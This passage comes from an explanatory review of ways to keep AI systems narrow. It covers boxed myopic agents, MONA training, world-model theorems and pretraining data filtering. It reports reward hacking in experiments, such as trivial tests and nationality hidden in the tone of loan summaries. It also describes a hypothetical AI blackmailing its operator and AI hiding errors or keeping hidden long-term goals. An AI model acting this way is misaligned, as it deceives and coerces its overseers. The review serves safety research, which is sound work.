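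However, people may act on a bad answer before they discover the fault. The operator could leave the room with the sequence of the enzyme that eats water pipes. BoMAI would have no incentive to mention the risk unless doing so would impress the operator. The room contains everything except the answer, so the company would still have to check the enzyme as carefully as if it had come from an unboxed system.

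Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the room, and it would have no reason to call off the threat once it had received the reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works if the operator recognises the threat and is willing to discard everything the session produced. But they acknowledge that an operator might carry out BoMAI's plan without knowing it.

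### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Many jobs, such as repairing servers, can't be done from a sealed room because the agent has to affect the outside world while it works. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes a training method that gives such agents a short horizon without sealing them off. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses several actions together to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

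Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns some reward for correct tests and more if the program passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards

so it learns to write easy tests, because these help it earn more at the next step. MONA trains it to maximise

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

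and ignores the rewards that actually arrive later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the long run, as long as the overseer can see in advance why they would.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything that happens after its current step. But the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step, so MONA does nothing to prevent single-step reward hacking, such as flattering a user or writing a program that looks up the answers to the tests.

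They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

| Environment | The agent's task | The multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without mentioning nationality, then decide using only the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary |
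| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a small grid, where a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in | Block the camera, then push in two boxes |

The agent in the first two environments was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. Both training methods used the same rewards there and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected what the agent learned about the first step.

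After about 500 training steps, the ordinary programming agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes it hard to say how large the benefit would be for a normal coding agent.

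In the loan environment, the researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent averaged more, although a monitor looking for references to nationality found almost none.

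The agent had learned to convey the information through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the applicant's nationality. They think this is because the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

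*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the original project's released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. This is useful evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from finding the hack.

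A fourth environment, an auction, was inconclusive. The researchers expected agents with ordinary training to learn to collude on low bids. The agents tried several ingenious ways to collude but never settled on it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can't easily learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. In Go this would be a loss with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. In most real work the reward is imperfect, so a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward.

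MONA does not limit an agent to human ability. If the overseer could tell exactly how well an expert would do from each position the agent might reach, the agent would choose the next step that led to the best of these positions, while the expert would sometimes choose a worse one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well as the expert. But in 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on existing systems, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

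Developers can also let the agent count rewards a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped the agent do its task when the overseer's estimates were unreliable, but the cheating returned when the agent counted rewards far enough ahead. Without any approval from the overseer, the agent had to count rewards further ahead to do the task at all.

If overseers see what happens after each step, their estimates may improve, but the agent can relearn the behavior that MONA is meant to prevent. The researchers tried a version of this in the loan environment, scoring each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again learned to hide hints about nationality in its summaries, because the hints influenced the copy. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final outcome and scores every step by it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.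 If the enzyme company used MONA, its chemists would have to rate each proposed batch before they saw the assay results.

In most real jobs the overseer's judgement would come from people or from a model trained to imitate them. Heath tested a simple version in Camera Dropbox, using one small program to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. The difference between the two predictions served as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails to get a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

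MONA also does not limit what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent may know how to set up an undetectable hack but will have no incentive from training to do so. They warn that it might still set one up if it acquired aims from another part of its training. BoMAI, by contrast, has its objective written directly into its planning algorithm.

### Are short-term systems enough?

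The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that most of AI's value would come from systems with short-term goals, meaning systems whose work people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or the design of a bridge. Long-term work, such as leading a company or a country, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

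They proposed comparing a company whose human chief executive uses AI engineers and advisers with a company run entirely by AI. They expected the AI-run company to have no overwhelming advantage, because the world is chaotic and, beyond some point, even a very intelligent planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb. They also cited Swedish data on men's scores in army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors averaged 7.4, although the chief executives earned three times as much.

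MONA produces something like an AI adviser rather than an AI chief executive, because its agents learn only from plans whose value an overseer can see. An adviser that suggests selling a product at a loss can explain that the aim is to gain market share, which people can measure. A chief executive might have a plan so complicated that the board would have to follow it blindly.

Christiano replied that AI probably did have its greatest advantage on short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could delay the most serious dangers significantly, though not indefinitely. He thought the Swedish data showed very little, partly because a test score measures only some of the abilities an executive needs. Another commenter objected that chaos limits predictions about systems that keep returning to similar states, whereas money and technology can keep growing. In this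 view, an AI that steadily accumulated both could gain an advantage without predicting the details.

Christiano disagreed mainly because he thought developers might create long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how well the software seems to work in its first hour. The AI may learn to hide errors or fake user reports. Months later the company notices, labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. The AI might learn not to tamper with the evidence, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people will eventually detect. In the second case, its goal now depends on what people discover months later, although the company only wanted it to do a short task. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance that this kind of tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the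 same techniques.

He also described how an AI might acquire a long-term goal by chance during training. If it understood its situation, it would do its short tasks well so that training would not change the goal. Many different long-term goals would lead to the same good performance, so tests of its behaviour might not reveal the difference. He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that this would become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

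Edelman replied that companies would have strong reasons to prevent tampering because it would hurt their business, and that they would ignore it only if the AI hid it almost perfectly. Christiano thought companies would probably adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. Otherwise, he expected competition to push them towards training away whatever failures they could see. Edelman also argued that hidden long-term goals would have to arise very consistently to defeat the general argument. Christiano agreed that occasional cases would be much less dangerous, but said developers might still be unable to tell which systems had such goals.

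Both of Christiano's mechanisms depend on training, and the proposals for short episodes only partly address them. The software company would avoid the tampering problem if it made every reward final at the end of the task and never trained on what it found out later. But it would then have to leave known faults uncorrected or correct them another way. Neither BoMAI nor MONA prevents a model from starting with a long-term goal it acquired earlier.

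The tasks that people give to AI agents have also become much longer since 2022. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines as how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and were starting to become too easy for models. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed or removed some tasks that were easy to reward-hack. A forum post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

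This does not refute Barak and Edelman, because people can still judge a day's programming on its own merits. A time horizon also measures how long a task takes a person, not how far ahead the model's goals reach. But Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, and developers now use it to train language models on tasks with many steps. If they reward only the finished work, the model can learn to use any early step to make a later one look better, as the programming agent did with its ten identical tests. To use MONA on a day-long task, developers would have to divide it into steps short enough to judge, and have an overseer judge each one.

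## How much of the world a capable agent must model

A MONA agent can do a long job in short steps because an overseer judges where each step leads. An agent working alone needs another source for that judgement. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot doesn't need an internal model of the world, because it can keep looking at the world and reacting to what it sees. If he was right, a system could be very capable and still know little about how its surroundings work.

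*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves for a broad class of agents that one able to achieve enough different multi-step goals must have learned, to some accuracy, a model of how its environment responds to its actions. For narrow AI, it matters how accurate this model has to be and how much of the world it has to cover.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

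Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. Richens and his co-authors define the term precisely, for an environment with a finite number of states and an agent with at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability p. A world model is an estimate of p for every combination of s, a and s′.

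Suppose a laboratory robot tries to pick up a plate and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The state is "arm above plate", the action is "grip", the outcome is "holding plate", and the probability p is 0.7. The theorem assumes that the robot always sees which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that it can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of n sub-goals, where n is the goal's depth, and it can include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by following a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

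The failure rate, δ (delta), compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance that any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition applies regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

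### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The proof describes how someone could recover the probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching its first action. An inspector who wanted to know what the robot had learned about its gripper could do this:

1. Give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways, both of which involve gripping a plate ten times. It can flash a green light first, and then at most k of the ten grips must succeed. Or it can flash a red light first, and then more than k must succeed.
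2. See which light it flashes. The robot has to commit itself before the first grip, so its best choice depends only on how reliable the gripper is.
3. Start with k at 0 and raise it until the robot switches from red to green.

If p is 0.7, the chance that more than six grips succeed is 65 per cent, so the robot should flash red when k is 6. The chance that at most seven succeed is 62 per cent, so it should flash green when k is 7. The inspector divides the midpoint, 6.5, by ten to estimate p as 0.65. A robot with a δ of 0.1 also has to switch between 6 and 7, because the wrong light at either value would give it less than two-thirds of the best possible chance.

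More grips give a finer estimate but need deeper goals. Ten grips need a depth of 21, because each one takes two sub-goals (get to the plate and grip, then get the required result) and the light takes one more. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the inspector can recover the whole model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

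For a p of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, this gives:

| Greatest goal depth, n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |

The first figure is useless, since any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the truth. At a depth of 101, the estimate must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (a δ of 0.9) on goals up to a depth of 1,001, the limit on the error is again about 0.07.

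The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also pass the inspector's test. Even so, the result is stronger than the 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite to claim that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that a controller that does the same thing in every state could count as a model under that theorem.

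### Agents that look one step ahead

The second theorem concerns myopic agents, here defined very strictly as agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every such goal, we cannot use its choices to bound any transition probability.

An agent needs much less knowledge to choose the best action than to predict what each action will do. Suppose a robot has two grippers and always uses the left one. If the robot is optimal, the left gripper must be at least as good as the right. But both might work 99 per cent of the time, or both 1 per cent of the time, and the robot would be right to choose the left one in either case.

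This supports the idea that a short horizon reduces what an agent needs to know, but it doesn't show that a myopic agent lacks detailed knowledge. A robot could choose its gripper by running a detailed simulation of the laboratory and still make the same choices as a robot without one. Developers who want to know whether a myopic agent has a detailed model therefore have to inspect its internals or its training data.

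Few practical systems are myopic in this sense. Even Boxed Myopic AI plans over many turns of conversation.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors included these:

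| Greatest goal depth used | After 500 training steps | After 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Experience made much more difference than depth. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely helped, probably because most of the remaining error lay in what the agents themselves had learned.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents. The method still worked well when an agent did well on average, which is encouraging because real agents also perform unevenly. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an inspector can recover a model that is already there, but not whether an agent built without one would develop one.

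### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that chooses at random can conceal some of what it doesn't know. If it tossed a coin to decide whether to flash the red or green light, it would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the gripper. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half. The inspector then looks for the point where the agent starts to choose green more often than red. This guarantee is weaker than the previous one. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest possible error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 before.

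The result also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as it needs to, though it might not know that it has achieved the goal. It has to think only about its first move, when it decides which result is more likely.

Cifuentes points out that this depends on defining the goals by the true state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the hidden probabilities. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same to the agent, those probabilities make no difference to what it should do. He leaves open how much an inspector could recover in less extreme cases.

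For narrow AI, this caveat may matter more than the theorem. The enzyme system's goals concern the numbers in its next table, so it has to predict those numbers but not everything in the laboratory that produces them. If its developers instead told it to make an enzyme that works in a recycling plant, it would have to know about things the table doesn't show.

Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. The goal with ten grips covers 1,024 orders of success and failure, whereas each of his goals offers a choice between only two sequences, such as "the next grip fails" or "the next three grips succeed". If p, the chance that a grip succeeds, is 0.7, these sequences have chances of 30 and 34 per cent, so the robot should choose the three successes. Four successes in a row have a chance of only 24 per cent, so if the second option requires four, the robot should choose the failure.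 From these two choices, the inspector can tell that an optimal robot's gripper works between about 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Longer sequences narrow the range further, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

An agent can therefore be much less general than the original theorem assumed and still need an accurate model. Developers can't remove that need by giving the agent simple goals if those goals are varied and long enough.

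### What a narrow agent can leave out

The theorems apply only to the environment in which the agent is competent. If the states and goals in that environment concern proteins, the agent has to learn how proteins respond to its actions, but the theorems don't imply that it must learn about governments or computer networks. This is the main reason to think that a narrow system can be capable without knowing about other domains.

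An environment can involve people without requiring the agent to model them. Suppose the laboratory robot sends plates away for washing and 95 per cent come back clean. It can use that number to plan without knowing whether a person or a machine washes them. If its goal is to have clean plates by Friday, it also has to know which days the plates get washed, and that depends on when people work. Longer and more exact goals tend to require the agent to model more of these details.

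The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other also rules out permanent shutdown, because there is no way back from it. The proof relies on trying the same action many times, which is impossible if the action gets the agent switched off for good. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a capable agent must understand its own off-switch. Still, an agent with plans lasting months, working where people sometimes switch machines off, would have a practical reason to learn about its off-switch.

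An agent may also fail to learn about rare events. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outcome. With a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest possible error is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could act as though the outcome never happened and still meet the definition of competence. The largest possible error falls below 0.001 only at depths above about 2,200. This might keep an agent from learning about an unusual inspection of its work, but also from learning that one enzyme in a thousand is poisonous.

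*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose abilities are uneven. It proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from only its goal and the current state, then no fixed failure rate below 1, relative to the best agent, can hold for goals of every depth. The paper therefore looks at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a suitable set of goals that depend on a particular transition, it must have an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. An agent that shops online might know exactly how a checkout form works and be wrong about the pages it never uses.

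This lets an inspector check an agent's knowledge piece by piece. But the inspector has to supply the true probability, so the method can confirm that an agent knows something only if the inspector already knows it. A failed check is also weak evidence of ignorance, because an agent with an accurate model may still plan badly.

Some agents work in several environments without being told which one they are in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that such an agent's memory must distinguish two environments if success in both leads through the same state but requires different actions there. Suppose a robot works in two laboratories with identical doors, one that it must push and one that it must pull. By the time it reaches the door, it must remember something that identifies the laboratory. It can forget any difference that never affects what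 it should do, such as the colour of the walls.

An agent with more varied goals can't forget as much. Yamin and colleagues also show that if an agent remembers enough to predict how well it would do at a rich enough set of test goals, an inspector can use its memory to work out roughly what each action would do next.

An agent trained in a narrow environment may still have a wide range of uses. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model of an environment can support plans for any well-defined objective in it, including ones the agent never trained on. For example, a system that has learned enough chemistry to design a useful enzyme may know most of what it needs to design a harmful one.

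### Models that are good enough for a few goals

The theorems explain when an agent needs a detailed model. Research on value equivalence asks the opposite question: how wrong can a model be and still lead to good decisions? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a calculation that many planning agents repeat:

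value of an action = reward now + γ × average value of the next state

where γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0. A model in which it always leads to a third state, worth 5, is wrong about what happens but gives the same average. If the agent's goal changes and the third state is now worth 20, the mistake matters.

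Two models are value equivalent if they give the same results in this calculation for a chosen set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a chosen set of ways to value the states. As the sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the true one. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete model has 1,900 numbers that can vary independently. With five policies, one for each action, which it always chooses, and ten independent ways to value the states, at most 1,000 of those numbers can still vary. With 20 independent ways to value the states, none can, and only the true model remains.

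An agent with a single reward has much more freedom in what it models. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires a model only to predict correctly how much total reward each policy would earn. Even when this requirement covers every possible policy, many different models can meet it, and planning with any of them leads to optimal behaviour. These models can be completely wrong about features that don't affect the reward, such as the background of a picture. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero's training pushes it towards such models, so a very strong game-player may need to represent only what affects its score.

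Another way to simplify a model is to treat similar states as the same state. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds how much worse an agent can do as a result, for several definitions of "similar". *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea and explains that loosening the definition makes the model smaller but the agent somewhat worse at its task.

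These results suggest that developers can keep a system narrow by giving it fewer kinds of goal, as well as by restricting what it senses, does, knows and plans for. A system with one fixed measure of success can perform well while being wrong about much more of the world than an assistant that has to do whatever its users ask.

One drawback is that the true model is always among the adequate ones, so an agent that could manage with a crude model may still learn a detailed one, especially if its training data makes this easy. Another is that the details a simple model leaves out may matter to people. If two enzymes break down plastic at the same rate but only one of them poisons fish, a system rewarded for speed can treat them as the same enzyme without losing any reward.

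### What an agent can learn through its interface

The results above concern the least an agent must know. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) give an upper limit on what it can learn from interaction. They were looking for more efficient ways to build a sandbox, a simulated world in which people can test an agent before releasing it. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle about a brain in a vat that receives from a computer the same signals it would get from a body.

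An agent's interface consists of the actions it can take, the observations and rewards it can receive, and the probabilities that connect them. If two worlds have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart by acting and observing, however intelligent it is. A sandbox for a robot therefore needs to simulate only what affects the robot's sensors, not the whole planet.

To find the simplest predictive model of an interface, Rosas and colleagues group together all histories that lead to the same predictions for every possible series of future actions. Suppose an agent can see whether a lamp is on and can press a switch that toggles it. After a million presses the agent has a long history, but its predictions depend only on whether the number of presses was odd or even, so the simplest model has two states. The agent can't learn from the lamp whether its electricity comes from a power station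 or a battery, or whether the lamp is part of a simulation.

Rosas and colleagues call this model the ε-transducer. They prove that it is the smallest model that can reproduce the interface using only information from the past, and that it contains all the predictive information an agent could extract. Developers in effect make this model smaller when they limit a system's sensors and actuators.

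The model of the interface may still be larger than the designers expect. If the lamp goes out whenever a caretaker finishes work, a complete model includes the caretaker's hours, just as the enzyme system could infer the laboratory's weekends from its tables. The limit also doesn't apply to anything the agent knew beforehand.

Smaller simulations are also harder to understand. Rosas and colleagues show that designers can sometimes shrink a simulation further by allowing some of its internal "probabilities" to be negative. The agent's observations keep the right probabilities, but the hidden states no longer describe anything that could happen, so people can't follow a sequence of events through them. To trace the cause of an agent's bad behaviour, a developer may need a different model that can run backwards from the outcome, and not every interface has one. All of these results assume that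 the simulation reproduces the interface perfectly, and the researchers leave approximate versions to later work.

Language models usually contain far more knowledge than their jobs require. As Zhu notes, the text they train on is full of descriptions of events, actions and consequences, so a model trained to predict it can learn how the world works even though nobody has given it a goal. A company may use such a model only to sort assay results, a job with one short goal and a tiny interface, but the model's knowledge of people and computers will depend mainly on its training text.

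## Language models with one subject filtered out

A company that wants a language model to know less about people and computers can filter out text about them before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers call the subject they want to leave out the forget domain and the subjects they want to keep the retain domain. Most of their experiments leave out medicine or the biology behind weapons, because developers worry about people misusing a model. But the results also help show whether a general model can stay ignorant of one subject and keep its other abilities.

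### Keywords, then a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A few hundred steps of further training can undo most safeguards that developers add to a finished model. The researchers therefore tried to keep their models from learning about biological threats in the first place:

1. A large language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
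2. A program searched the training data for those terms. Most documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained to tell threat-related documents from ordinary biology, read the rest and rejected those that scored above a threshold.
4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. Every model saw 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some other text more than once.

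In the simplest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. This also removed a lot of harmless biology, since a word like "pathogen" appears in many ordinary articles. Adding the classifier let the researchers keep some of this material, and even with both stages used throughout, filtering took only 0.83 per cent as much computation as training.

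The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could do well without knowing the biology, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, while guessing should score about 25 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model judged each answer separately and could not compare them.

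| Filter | Forget domain, multiple choice | Forget domain, answers judged separately | MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | Average of four general tests, including MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the last part of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

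On the second version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general abilities hardly changed, which surprised the researchers, given how much text they had removed. Two of the averages rose, but mostly because of a single test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the rise is weak evidence that filtering helps. None of these tests requires much multi-step reasoning, and the unfiltered model got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right, so the experiment shows that filtering did little harm to a fairly weak model.

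### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the ignorance would last by training the finished models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after their initial training.

One of those other safeguards, called circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. Further training on general Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. A likely reason is that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the network, whereas a filtered model would have to learn it.

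The researchers acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not very much. It is about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data, and the extra training took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good material on a dangerous subject would be harder to obtain than computing power. The documents and tests they used, which cover fairly harmless biology, cost more than $200,000 to make.

The material is easier to get for proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that do much the same work as the enzyme system. The models got worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins. This effect grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But further training on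 sequences from the missing families restored what the models had lost, at a cost of about $80 for the largest ones.

Filtered subjects may also become easier to teach as models' general ability improves. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), models with 7 billion parameters were first trained without text about capital cities or the programming language Rust. They later learned the missing subject from a few per cent of the text normally used to teach it, presumably because they already had the language and general skills it depends on. A model that reasons well enough to be useful may therefore need only a little extra training to learn whatever its developers left out.

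Developers can try to make the filtered subject harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on text without medicine, but interrupted this training with steps that deliberately made it worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the model then needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they added documents with deliberately wrong biology. Their models' scores on real biology often went up, perhaps because the models still learned from the documents what biology questions look like.

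### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can get the missing knowledge from its prompt, without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the forget domain and had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model.

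Filtering removed facts from the models but left them able to read and use new ones. This helps if the goal is to preserve human-like reasoning, but the ignorance lasts only until someone supplies the information. A filtered model with a search engine can look up what it never learned. If the enzyme company pasted its procedure for shutting down servers into a prompt, a model that had never read about servers could probably answer questions about the procedure.

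The test only required the models to find an answer in a short text. Planning a complicated project from a few papers is much harder, and a model without the background knowledge might misread the papers. But stronger models learn more from a prompt, so the missing background probably matters less as models improve.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model adds little to the danger. This is a reasonable reply to concerns about a person misusing the model, but it doesn't address the risk of an agent that works against people, because the agent does the searching itself.

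The researchers found that circuit breaking could stop a filtered model from using the abstracts. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood further training on the subject together with an abstract in the prompt. A developer that keeps control of a filtered model can take advantage of its ability to use supplied text by connecting it to a restricted database only when a trusted user needs the information.

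### Filtering words instead of documents

A travel article about Kenya might include one sentence about malaria tablets. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or leave that sentence in the training data. Models can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as the forget domain and used biology as the main test of nearby knowledge that should survive. They compared two methods, which treat a sentence like "She took warfarin before the train left" differently:

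- With loss masking, the model still reads "warfarin", but its training ignores how well it predicted that word. The word can still help it predict what comes next.
- With removal, a blank marker also replaces "warfarin", so the model never sees it.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At a middle size, they varied how much text the filters removed. For any given loss of medical knowledge, token filtering removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

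They expressed the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times less computation an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown was about 7,000-fold for the largest model trained with token removal, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure is probably less exact because it lies well outside the range of models in the study, the smallest of which would have used roughly one nine-hundredth of the largest model's computation.

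Other tests support the same conclusion. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. Their written answers to health questions were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and one model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

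Token removal was also harder to reverse. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many medical tokens as one treated with RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after training. With document filtering, it needed only 1.5 times as many. The gap that filtering creates grows with model size, but larger models needed less retraining to catch up, as a share of their original training, whichever method the researchers used.

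A model that knows no medicine might invent answers to health questions, so developers may want it to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

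The researchers think token filtering helps with teaching refusal because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The resulting refusals are crude, however. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

Token filtering depends on accurate labels. Whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security depends on the words around it, so Rathi and Radford used a classifier that reads the text in both directions. When they deliberately added label errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Removing everything doubtful can compensate for this, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities. They also warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill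 from the few examples the filter misses.

### Giving the subject its own part of the network

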